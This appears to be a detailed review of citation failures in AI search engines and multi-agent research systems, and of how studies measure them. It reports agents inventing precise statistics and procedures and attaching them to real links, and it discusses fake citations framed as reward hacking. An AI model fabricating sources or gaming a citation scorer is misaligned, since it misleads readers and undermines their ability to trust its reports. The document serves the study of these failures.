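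None of the categories covers 403 replies, so it isn't clear where those went. OtterlyAI also says in one place that it checked 20 million addresses and in another that it had so far checked about a third of them. Its most useful figure is the 8.7% for missing pages, which is within the range that Rao and colleagues found, but this figure doesn't separate dead pages from invented ones. OtterlyAI describes all of them as sources that once existed, but most invented addresses also return a 404.

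### Whether a paywalled source is a failure

The newspaper article about Port Ellery's travel survey may contain the exact figure in the answer. If it does, it supports the claim under Rashkin and colleagues' test, because the test assumes that the reader has the page. But a reader without a subscription can't use the article to check the figure, just as they couldn't use a dead link.

A gated page should not automatically count as a failure. Many academic journals charge for access, while weaker sources are often free, so an engine that avoided paywalls would often replace a good source with a poor one. Books and journals have long cited works that most readers could consult only in a library. A gated page also usually shows a headline, a date and an opening paragraph or abstract, which let a reader confirm that the source exists and is on the right subject, and sometimes that it makes the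 claim.

Citation errors are harder to catch when the source is behind a paywall. Rao and colleagues cite a test of software that checks whether research papers have been misrepresented. The software was almost always right when it could read the cited paper, but only 66% to 80% accurate when the paper was behind a paywall. People who can see only an abstract have the same difficulty.

Researchers don't agree on how to count pages that can't be opened. Onweller and colleagues count them as failures, while Rao and colleagues exclude 403 errors from their failures. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that a source the checker can't reach may be a real work behind a paywall or an obscure-sounding one that doesn't exist. Its main analysis treats an answer as missing data if none of the cited sources could be verified. A second analysis counts unverifiable sources as fabricated,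 to test how much this choice affects the results.

Chu and colleagues rate access to a page on three levels rather than as a yes or no: directly accessible; restricted or available only as an archived copy; and unavailable. A paywalled article falls into the middle level because a checker can confirm that it exists but cannot read it.

This works best if the checker records whether a source supports the claim separately from whether readers can open it. The newspaper article would then count as supporting the claim but open only to subscribers. That link is enough for a subscriber, or for a student whose library subscribes. Other readers need a second link to an open page with the same figure, and the city's own survey would be the obvious choice.

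## Citation errors in multi-step research agents

An engine that answers after a single search usually gives the model passages from the pages themselves. In a research agent, the model that writes the report may see only other models' notes on the pages, with links attached. If a note is wrong, the report can repeat it accurately and still mislead the reader.

### Who reads the pages

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a typical division of work. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, each with its own part of the question. The subagents search the web and return condensed findings. The lead agent decides whether it needs more research and then writes the report. A separate "CitationAgent" then goes through the report and the documents to decide where citations belong.

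The agents condense their findings partly because a model can process only a limited amount of text. The lead agent's limit was 200,000 tokens, which Anthropic estimates is about 80 average web pages. But condensing can lose details, as search snippets can. If a subagent's note on Port Ellery gives only "34% cycle to work", a lead agent writing about weekly cycling would have to open the survey to find that the figure is monthly.

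Other systems give the writer different material. The lead agent in Nvidia's AI-Q receives a plan, a list of URLs, and the researchers' notes with search excerpts appended. In *VeriTrace* (2026), the agent that plans further research receives summaries of the findings but no quotations from the pages. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a copy of every page behind its notes. Its writer has no web access but can open the saved copies.

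### Tracing an error to its origin

When a report has a bad citation, the final text does not show which agent made the mistake. Hirsch and colleagues traced such mistakes in AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on a common benchmark for research agents. Their method works backwards from the report:

1. Find a sentence that needs a citation but that its cited pages do not support.
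2. Collect everything that the agent that wrote the sentence had received.
3. Have an LLM judge copy out the parts of that material that support the sentence.
4. Check whether those parts fully support it and whether the agent passed on their citations. If not, blame this agent and stop.
5. Otherwise, move to the agent that wrote the supporting text and repeat the test, until an error turns up or the trail reaches a web page.

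The researchers used the pages stored in each system's logs, so a site that blocked their software could not distort the results. They sorted the errors into the four types described earlier. One is hallucination, where the agent's material does not fully support the sentence. In the other three, the agent relied on uncited input, passed on only some of the citations, or dropped them all. For example, an AI-Q researcher agent linked a note to Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter, but the lead agent paraphrased the note without the link.

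A sentence labelled a "hallucination" here can still be true, and may even appear on the cited page. In one case, the lead agent added points that no other agent had passed on, and the page discussed some of them. Hirsch and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had prior knowledge of the subject.

The cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. The table shows how often each main agent made a mistake, alongside its share of the errors in the final reports.

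| System | Agent | Model | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Lead agent | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| MS-Agent | Lead agent | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter, which drafts the chapters | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 0% |
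| TrajectoryKit | Lead agent | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% |

AI-Q's researcher agents made mistakes more than twice as often as its lead agent but received far less of the blame. This is partly because many of their sentences never reached the report, and partly because the method checks the final writer first and stops at the first error. If a researcher agent invents a figure and the lead agent then drops the link, only the lead agent is blamed. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors to which the lead agent contributed, and some of those sentences may already have been wrong when it received them.

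The types of error also differed. About 70% of the errors blamed on AI-Q's lead agent concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In MS-Agent, 99% of the lead agent's errors concerned citations. Its reports sometimes cited the internal number of a note instead of a web page, which is useless to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the final errors were hallucinations. Its lead agent repeatedly made up precise statistics and attached them to real sources. In *Beyond fabrication*, by contrast, most of the unsupported numbers matched a number elsewhere in the agents' files.

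Agents were most reliable when they dealt with one page at a time. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had errors in 0.9% of sentences, while AI-Q's summaries of several search results had errors in 62.0%. This suggests many errors arise when an agent combines sources, but the two systems also used different models for these summaries. Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the model explains much of the variation between agents. To test that, they would need to run the same system with the same model in every role.

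The tracing is also only moderately accurate. Its labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. The main results come from 20 questions, so small differences between the shares mean little.

### A statistic that kept its link

One of the errors in AI-Q concerned how much pension funds invest in infrastructure. It reached the reader in three steps:

1. A researcher received several documents. Some of them contained the figures it needed, but a report from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, did not support them.
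2. The researcher wrote that infrastructure made up roughly 6–7% of the assets of large public-pension investors and about 9% of those of public pension reserve funds. It attributed both figures to the OECD's 2023 survey and linked only to the OECD report.
3. The lead agent repeated the figures, the attribution and the link in the final report.

The lead agent's sentence matched the researcher's note and had the same citation, so a check of the lead agent alone found no error. The mistake appeared only when the method compared the note with its source documents. The figures may well be right, because another document contained them, but a reader cannot confirm them in the cited OECD report.

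Rewording can make an error harder to notice. In another case, a researcher invented a procedure for Google's cloud service, including commands that do not appear in the linked documentation. The lead agent reduced this to a vague sentence about scheduled limits and kept the link. Readers could easily have looked up the commands, but the vague sentence looks plausible because the linked page covers the same subject.

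Early mistakes seem to have less effect on what agents do next. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six research agents on 100 questions chosen because agents tend to do badly on them. For the five agents whose plans they could see, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps relied on something the agent had earlier made up. That measure covers only planning, so it would not count a false note that the agent copied into its report.

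### From 2 tool calls to 150

If errors arise when agents combine sources, longer research could make citations worse. Onweller and colleagues tested this by limiting GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to different numbers of tool calls, such as searches. They scored the reports with the three tests from their main comparison. The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
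|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout.

The average fall in accuracy given in the abstract, "approximately 42%", is in percentage points. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 61.9 points and Claude's by 22.1, for an average of 42.0. The relative fall was about 53%, because the two models' average accuracy went from 79.3% to 37.3%.

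Much of that fall occurs at the two ends of the table. Between 10 and 100 calls, GPT-5.4 lost 8.7 points and Claude lost 15.7, an average of about 12. GPT-5.4's final score also looks unusually low. In the main comparison, the model passed the fact check 47.7% of the time, even though the commercial models there made 73 to 211 calls.

Onweller and colleagues do not report how many citations each score is based on, but some samples may be small. Claude's 80.0% could be four citations out of five, and its scores at 50 calls would fit a sample of 49. With so few citations, a difference of several points between neighbouring rows could easily be chance. The downward trend is more convincing because it appears in both models.

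Onweller and colleagues attribute the trend to information overload, in which a model is more likely to confuse passages when it has more of them to combine. The results from Zhan and colleagues fit this explanation. Depending on the agent, 7% to 21% of claims cited a page that did not support them even though the agent had retrieved another page that did. The agents also made less use of pages they found late in their research, even when those pages were more relevant.

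Another possibility is that longer reports have more gaps to fill. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, examined two open research agents on 100 tasks each. In 80 reports, the agent running on Step-3.5-Flash added material that its sources did not support, often because it lacked evidence for something the report was supposed to include. The agent running on GPT-5 did this in 25 reports but departed from the user's instructions in 51. Long research therefore does not lead to the same failure in every agent, though the comparison cannot show whether the difference came from the agents' designs or their models.

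Onweller and colleagues' program may also have caused part of the fall, because it applied a link at the end of a passage to the unlinked sentences before it. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5 tends to put several citations at the end of a paragraph, and they blame this for its lower citation accuracy in their tests. If GPT-5.4 does the same and its paragraphs grow longer with more research, the program would count some of its correct citations as failures. Readers would also have to guess which link belongs to which sentence.

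The claims may also change as the model searches more. It may write only a few general sentences after two searches, which are easy to support, but include dozens of dates and percentages after 100. To isolate the effect of overload, researchers could ask for the same set of facts each time and add irrelevant pages to the model's material.

### Does more searching find better sources?

There is good evidence that extra searching can help an agent find information. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic found that the number of tokens an agent used explained 80% of the variation in performance. In *DeepStress* (2026), models set to reason at length kept improving when allowed more tool calls, while models whose number of calls varied little plateaued early.

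*W&D* (2026) tested agents that make several tool calls at once. When an agent had at most 10 turns, more calls per turn consistently improved its accuracy on BrowseComp, but with 100 turns, a moderate number of calls per turn worked best.

Results for academic paper searches are also mixed. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a research agent found about ten times the share of relevant papers that a plain keyword search found. The agent read the full paper it was finding references for and followed citations between papers. But in *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), the first search produced about two-thirds of the relevant papers that the agents saw, and later searches added few.

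More calls do not always produce more papers. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), a Qwen model collected 629 candidate papers with about 39 calls, while a DeepSeek model collected 463 with about 61. *TaxoBench* (2026) found that newer agents recovered more of the papers experts had cited, but mainly because they listed more papers, so a smaller share of their lists was relevant.

None of these results contradicts the depth experiment, because they measure whether an agent finds the right answer or paper, not whether the pages it cites support what it writes. An agent could find Port Ellery's survey on its fortieth search and still cite it for the wrong figure.

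Zhu and colleagues come closer to testing both. They had their system write reports on ten questions after 3, 5 or 10 rounds of research. Going from 3 rounds to 5 added about 12 sources, and going from 5 to 10 added about five more. Scores improved with each increase, except for readability, which fell slightly at 10 rounds. They did not report citation accuracy for each number of rounds.

They did report citation accuracy for whole systems, and these results suggest that more citations don't necessarily mean worse ones. With GPT-5, their system averaged 113 supported citations per report, and 60.0% of its citations were accurate. LangChain's Open Deep Research, using the same model, averaged 22 supported citations, with an accuracy of 34.7%. How an agent organises its sources may therefore matter more than how many it collects.

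### Asta and claims from memory

Asta, a research assistant that the Allen Institute for AI launched in August 2025, stays closer to its sources by writing literature reviews from the papers' own words instead of another agent's summary. According to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2025), Asta searches an academic index, collects up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, and keeps the 50 most relevant passages. It then extracts quotations, sorts them by theme and uses them to write each section.

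When Asta has no relevant passage for a claim, it can label the claim "LLM memory". The reader then knows that the statement came from the model's training and has no source to check. In the other designs, such a claim might appear without explanation or with a link that does not support it.

Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa put ten questions about the study of science to Asta on 29 October 2025 and again four days later. Its reports cited an average of about 26 papers in the first round and 27 in the second. The "LLM memory" label appeared in the first round but almost never in the second. The study did not test whether the cited papers supported the claims, so it does not show that Asta's citations are more accurate. The label also depends on Asta detecting that it lacks evidence. If the model writes a claim from memory and has a passage on the same topic, it could still cite that passage as support.

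The sources also changed between rounds. For one question, only 13 of the 38 papers from the first round appeared again in the second, while for another, 21 of 22 did. In half of the reports, Asta cited more papers than it had marked as relevant during its search. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa suspect a hidden selection step, but they also write that Asta can cite papers mentioned in the passages it quotes, using those papers' abstracts, which could more simply explain at least some of the extra papers. If a review article misreports a figure from an earlier study and the study's abstract doesn't give that figure, Asta could repeat the error and link to the study itself.

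## How citation failures are measured

Studies of the same product can reach very different failure rates. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that 73% of the cited statements in reports collected from Gemini's research agent in July 2025 matched their sources. A month later, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that only 50% of the same agent's citations were accurate. Google may have changed the agent in between, but the two teams also asked different questions, counted different things and used different judges.

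### Recall and precision

Many studies use two measures that Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Recall starts from the statements in an answer, and precision starts from its links:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ statements that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

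An engine needs both high citation recall and high citation precision. If it cited every page on the web after each sentence, its recall would be high but its precision would be close to zero. If it wrote ten sentences and cited only one page, which supported the first sentence, its precision would be 100% but its recall only 10%.

Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as one statement. They held that every sentence about the outside world needs a citation, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempted only sentences about the system itself and questions to the user.

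Under their rule for partial support, a citation that supports only part of a sentence counts as good if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. Otherwise it lowers precision. In one of their examples, an engine writes that the health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol, with one link for each benefit. Each page supports half the sentence, and together they support all of it, so both links count as good. Precision is (*F* + *P*) ÷ *N*, where *F* is the number of citations with full support, *P* is the number of partial ones that pass this rule, and *N* is the total number of citations.

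In February and March 2023, the researchers put 1,450 questions to each of four engines, and 34 trained people rated the answers.

| Engine | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% |

YouChat rarely cited anything, which lowers the average recall. The other three engines average 65%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), is about 71% for both Bing Chat and Perplexity. The score does not show that Bing Chat left more sentences without support, while Perplexity attached more bad links.

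High precision does not guarantee a useful answer. When the researchers asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from its sources. The links supported those sentences, but they didn't answer the question. Across the four engines, higher precision went with lower usefulness ratings (correlation of −0.96). This is weak evidence of a general trade-off, because it rests on only four average usefulness ratings, all between 4.34 and 4.62 on a five-point scale.

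### ALCE and automatic scoring

Human rating is slow and expensive, so Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE. Systems answer 3,000 questions using fixed collections of 100-word passages. A language model trained to decide whether one text implies another then takes the place of the human raters. Its verdict, φ(passages, statement), is 1 if the passages imply the statement and 0 if they don't. The scoring works as follows:

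- Recall: a statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ is 1 for all its cited passages taken together. Otherwise it scores 0.
- Precision: a citation scores 1 if its statement passed on recall and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if φ is 0 for its passage alone and still 1 for the other cited passages without it.

In the cycling example, neither page supports the whole sentence alone, but the sentence loses full support if either is removed, so both citations score 1. If the engine added a third page that supported the whole sentence, the first two would count as irrelevant. Gao and colleagues' human raters were more lenient, accepting any citation with at least partial support as long as the sentence passed on recall.

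The results below are for two OpenAI models of 2023, each with five passages to read.

| Questions | ChatGPT recall | ChatGPT precision | GPT-4 recall | GPT-4 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions | 73.6% | 72.5% | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| "How" and "why" questions from Reddit | 51.1% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 50.1% |
| Questions with a list as the answer | 20.5% | 20.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% |

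ChatGPT's recall varied by 53 percentage points across question sets, while changing the model moved recall by no more than about seven points on any set. A failure rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which questions were asked.

Fixed passages make a test repeatable but leave out the dead links and paywalls of the live web. Few researchers have reused each other's tests. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, found only two benchmarks used more than once. One was ALCE, which nine studies used.

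### DeepTRACE's two matrices

The DeepTRACE audit, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, also examines sources that an answer lists but does not cite for a given statement. Browser scripts collect each answer from the product's public website. A language model splits the answer into statements and marks those that do not help to answer the question. Software then downloads the listed pages and builds two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source:

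- The citation matrix has a 1 wherever the answer cites that source for that statement.
- The support matrix has a 1 wherever an LLM judge finds that the source supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites it there.

The paper's small example is an answer with seven statements, six of them relevant, and five sources. It contains seven citations:

| Statement | Sources cited | Result |
|---|---|---|
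| 1 | 1 | Supported (source 4 also supports it) |
| 2 | 2 | Supported (source 5 also supports it) |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | Neither supports it, and nor does any other source |
| 4 | 2 | Supported |
| 5 | 5 | Supported |
| 6 | 4 | Not supported by source 4, but another source supports it |

The support matrix contains ten 1s in all. Six of the audit's eight measures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
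|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | Citations that have support ÷ all citations | 4/7 |
| Citation thoroughness | Citations that have support ÷ all 1s in the support matrix | 4/10 |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ relevant statements | 1/6 |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the answer never cites ÷ listed sources | 0/5 |
| Source necessity | Fewest sources that can support every supported statement ÷ listed sources | 3/5 |
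| Relevant statements | Relevant statements ÷ all statements | 6/7 |

The other two measures apply to debate questions and test whether an answer is one-sided or overconfident.

Citation accuracy is close to Liu and colleagues' precision, but thoroughness differs from their recall. Statement 1 cites source 1, which supports it, so it would count fully towards recall. It lowers thoroughness because the answer could also have cited source 4. A reader who has one good source may not need a second, so a low thoroughness score can be harmless.

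### DeepTRACE's results

The audit used 303 questions, of which 168 came from a debate website and 135 from experts in various fields. The results are for 27 August 2025.

| System | Citation accuracy | Thoroughness | Relevant statements | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary search* | | | | |
| You.com | 68.3% | 24.4% | 75.5% | 30.8% |
| Bing Chat | 65.8% | 20.5% | 79.3% | 23.1% |
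| Perplexity | 49.0% | 23.0% | 82.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 39.8% | 23.8% | 85.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5 | 31.4% | 17.9% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| *Research agents* | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 72.3% | 83.5% | 45.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 9.1% | 22.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 27.1% | 12.4% | 53.6% |
| YouChat ARI | 39.33% | 96.77% | 37.15% | 62.85% |

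No system reached 90% citation accuracy, the level that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call acceptable. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy as a research agent and the lowest with ordinary search, so a model's name is a poor guide to how well a product cites. YouChat ARI listed about 199 sources per answer and found nearly all the good citations available, but six in ten of its citations were bad.

Gemini's accuracy is uncertain because the paper gives 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. The last column has a more serious problem. It should show a share of the relevant statements, so it need not add up to 100% with the column before it, but it does so exactly for YouChat ARI and both versions of GPT-5. The calculation may have counted irrelevant sentences as unsupported, though that would not explain Gemini's figures. The figures for Perplexity's research agent are similarly doubtful, since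 58% of its citations were accurate although almost none of its relevant statements supposedly had a supporting source. Citation accuracy is the safer column to use because it depends less on the relevance labels.

### Citations, claims and answers

The small DeepTRACE example can produce four failure rates. Three of the seven citations fail (43%). Two of the six relevant statements (33%) have no support at their own links, but only one (17%) has no support from any listed source. The answer contains a failure, so the failure rate per answer is 100%.

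The rate per answer rises quickly with the number of citations. Suppose 30% of an engine's citations fail, and that one failure does not make another more or less likely. The chance that all *n* citations in an answer are good is 0.7^*n*, so the share of answers with at least one failure is 1 − 0.7^*n*:

| Citations in the answer | Answers with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 3 | 65.7% |
| 7 | 91.8% |
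| 11 | 98.0% |

Counting failed claims instead of failed links can lower the rate. If the same engine puts two links after every claim, and a claim passes when either link supports it, only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of claims fail. This engine's failure rate could therefore be correctly reported as 9%, 30% or 98%, depending on what is counted.

Real failures are not independent. If they were, the rates that Xu and colleagues found for AI Overviews would mean that 78% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim, but only about 58% did. Some overviews probably have several unsupported claims and others none, and overviews also vary in length. The formula is still useful for interpreting figures like CiteTrace's, where up to 96% of a model's answers had at least one failure of some kind.

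### Partial support

A page that supports half a sentence could count as a success or a failure, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, tested four research agents on 100 questions. An LLM judge gave each pair of claim and source 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. The researchers published the average score and the share of pairs with full support. Since the average equals the share with full support minus the share with none, the two figures are enough to calculate the rest:

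| Research agent | Average score | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.49 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 0.55 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 0.46 | 55% | 36% | 9% |

If partial support counts as a failure, OpenAI's agent has the lowest failure rate, at 29%, and Gemini's has the highest, at 45%. If it counts as a pass, their positions reverse, with Gemini's at 9% and OpenAI's at 22%.

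Neither choice is right for every sentence. Fan and colleagues scored each source separately, so both links in the cycling example would get 0 even though together they support the whole sentence. A page that confirms a figure but not the year would also get 0, and that citation could mislead a reader. DeepTRACE's judge also chooses among full, partial and no support, but the support matrix has only 1s and 0s, and the paper does not explain whether partial support counts as 1 or 0.

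### Three studies of the same agents

Three 2025 studies tested research agents from some of the same companies. Each figure is the share of citations, or of cited statements, that had support.

| Research agent | Li and colleagues | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.9% | 79.1% | 71% |
| Gemini | 72.9% | 50.3% | 55% |
| Perplexity | Not tested | 58.0% | 56% |

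The results for Perplexity are close, while those for Gemini differ by more than 20 points. The questions used may explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues asked for literature reviews, using prompts derived from published survey papers, so an agent could often cite a paper that states its findings outright. More than half of DeepTRACE's questions came from public debates and often assumed an answer, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An agent that accepts such a premise may struggle to find a page that supports it. Recall also varied by type of question in the 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, where the average ranged from 63.4% for factual questions with a short answer to 44.3% for essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam.

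The measured rate also depends on how unreadable pages are counted. DeepTRACE's software failed to read about 15% of the URLs, and the researchers excluded them from any calculation that needed the page's text. They argue that readers probably couldn't open these pages either, but many sites that block software open normally in a browser. Suppose 15% of the citations from GPT-5's research agent led to such pages. Its accuracy would be 79.1% with those pages excluded, about 67% if they all counted as failures, and about 82% if they all supported their statements.

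Test results can also differ between a product and the model inside it. Li and colleagues collected reports by hand from the websites of OpenAI's and Google's research agents. They also tested several models through the developer interface, using their own search tools and allowing at most five tool calls. OpenAI's research agent ran on a model called o3, and 78.9% of its cited statements matched their sources. When o3 ran with the researchers' tools, the figure was 31.4%. The comparison does not isolate the cause, because OpenAI had also adapted the agent for research and let it search for longer, but it shows that developer test results can be misleading when applied to the product people use.

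Results can be much older than their publication date. DeepTRACE appeared at a 2026 conference, but its data, which include GPT-4.5, are more than a year old. The researchers used public websites because they wanted to test what users see. Companies can change those products without notice, so repeating the audit today would test different systems under some of the same names.

### What an LLM judge is shown

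DeepTRACE needed about 80,000 decisions on whether a page supported a sentence, far too many to make by hand. For each decision, the judge received one sentence from the answer and the full text of one page, but not the question, the neighbouring sentences or the other cited pages. It then rated the support as "full", "partial" or "none".

This creates two problems. The first step copies each sentence unchanged, so the judge may receive "It rose to 19% the next year" without the context that shows which city or measure "it" refers to. Rashkin and colleagues' test would restore that context first. The judge also receives only one source at a time. In Buchmann and Gurevych's example about the coup in Kinshasa, neither document alone supports the answer, so it would count as unsupported. ALCE avoids this second problem by joining the cited passages before testing them.

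Li and colleagues divide the work into smaller steps. A language model extracts the cited statements, searches each cited page for the passage most likely to support the statement, and compares the two. The system keeps the passage, so a person can check the decision without reading the whole page.

### Agreement with people

To validate a judge, researchers have people label a sample of the same pairs and compare their labels with the judge's. The simplest measure is the share of pairs on which they agree, but a poor judge can score well on it. If a person and a judge each passed a random 90% of citations, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of them.

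Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (*a* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the person and the judge agreed on 90% of the citations, and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or only 0.44. ALCE's automatic scores agreed with people on about 85% of cases for recall and 78% for precision, which gives kappas of 0.698 and 0.525.

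DeepTRACE had people label 100 pairs, and their labels had a correlation of 0.62 with the judge's. If about half the pairs had support, the judge and the people would have disagreed on roughly 19 of the 100. Because the sample is small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.7. The main text lists GPT-5 as the default judge, but an appendix lists GPT-4 as the model compared with people, so the 0.62 may not apply to the judge that produced the results.

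A good agreement score can also come from a weak test. Fan and colleagues adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores for 120 reports matched those of three experts, then measured agreement on those same reports. The average gap was 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it would probably be larger on reports not used in the adjustment. They also compared average scores for whole reports, so a judge that wrongly passed one citation and wrongly failed another could still match the experts perfectly.

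Human raters sometimes disagree too. In the 2023 study, three people rated each of 250 answers, and any two of them agreed on a little over 82% of decisions for the hardest judgement. It is therefore unreasonable to expect an automated judge to match one person's labels much more closely than another person would.

### How judging errors change a rate

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a failure rate, especially when failures are uncommon. Let *f* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of bad citations that the judge catches, and *e* the share of good citations that it wrongly fails. Then:

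reported rate = *s* × *f* + *e* × (1 − *f*)

Suppose 10% of citations are bad, and the judge catches 80% of them but also fails 10% of the good ones. It would report a failure rate of 17% (8% from bad citations and 9% from good ones), and more than half of the reported failures would be false alarms. Researchers who have used human labels to estimate *s*, the share of bad citations caught, and *e*, the share of good ones failed, can calculate the true failure rate, *f*. Agnoli and colleagues made this kind of correction for health overviews.

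Automatic scores also become less reliable when a system uses them to choose its answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. On the ambiguous factual questions, the automatic score rose 8.6 points, from 75.3% to 83.9%, but the score from human raters rose only 4.6 points. About half the apparent gain came from picking answers that happened to suit the scoring model.

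A judge may also favour answers from its own company's models. DeepTRACE used an OpenAI model as its judge, and an OpenAI product came first. Favouritism is unlikely to be the main explanation, because GPT-5 with ordinary search, also from OpenAI, came last under the same judge.

### Numbers and long pages

The hardest numbers to judge are real figures that are attached to the wrong thing, such as Port Ellery's monthly 34% given as a weekly rate. Every unsupported number that the language model accepted in *Beyond fabrication* had this kind of error.

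Long pages also make citations harder to check. DeepTRACE's judge received the whole page at once and could miss one line in a long PDF. Shortening the page can remove the evidence, as could happen in Onweller and colleagues' relevance test. Li and colleagues look for the best passage first, which helps with length but can make numbers harder to check, because the passage may leave out the heading that goes with the figure.

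Depending on the page, the judge's errors can therefore make an engine look worse than it is, by overlooking evidence, or better, by accepting a number from the wrong row. DeepTRACE's comparison with people did not separate statistics from other statements or long pages from short ones, so its figure of 0.62 doesn't show how well the judge handled statistics or long pages. A study of statistics in long reports would need its own human-labeled sample, including many cases where the number appears on the cited page but refers to something else.

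### Models in use in late 2026

No study seems to have published a citation failure rate for the leading models of late 2026. The closest is *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), which tested nine research agents, including ChatGPT's with GPT-6, on 40 tasks in Chinese and English. It scores each report's evidence against criteria written for the task, which cover source quality and support for the claims. The grading system opens cited pages only to check claims that could affect its judgement of a report, and does not score these checks separately. A report could therefore score well on evidence even if many of the links beside its minor claims are bad.

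The evaluator agreed with people's preference between two reports in 69 of 80 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.746. This does not show how accurately the evaluator judges a single citation.

The most recent rates for individual citations or statements come from the spring 2026 tests of commercial models and the September tests of health overviews. Newer models may well do better, but this isn't guaranteed, as Oumi found when Google moved AI Overviews to Gemini 3.

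## Ways to prevent and repair citation failures

No single check can catch every kind of bad citation. For example, a program that tests links will miss a wrong percentage, and one that compares numbers will miss an off-topic page.

| Remedy | Failures it can catch | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only retrieved addresses | Invented URLs | Dead URLs and wrong pages | Loses real addresses that the model remembers |
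| Test links before display | Invented and dead URLs | Any page that opens | A delay, and doubt about sites that block programs |
| Have software copy the quotation | Misquotations | A real quotation that doesn't support the claim | More text for the reader |
| Check numbers and support after writing | Unsupported claims and off-topic citations | The checker's own mistakes | Computing time, and some good claims lost |
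| Train the model to cite | Unsupported claims and missing citations | Whatever the training reward overlooks | Training, and many judged examples |
| Save the page as the model read it | Dead URLs and pages that change later | Anything wrong from the start | Storage, and publishers' objections |
| Leave the checks to readers | Anything visible on the page | Most failures, because few readers look | Readers' time |

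The bicycle shop's page could pass every automatic check in the table because the engine retrieved it, the link opens, and the page contains the sentence word for word. To keep such pages out, a developer has to filter or rank sources by type before the model writes its answer.

### Allowing only retrieved addresses

To keep a model from making up addresses, the system can give each retrieved page a short identifier and have the model cite that instead. Software then looks up the identifier in the list of retrieved pages and inserts the address. If the identifier isn't on the list, the software drops the link or prompts the model to try again. The lookup takes almost no time and needs no second model.

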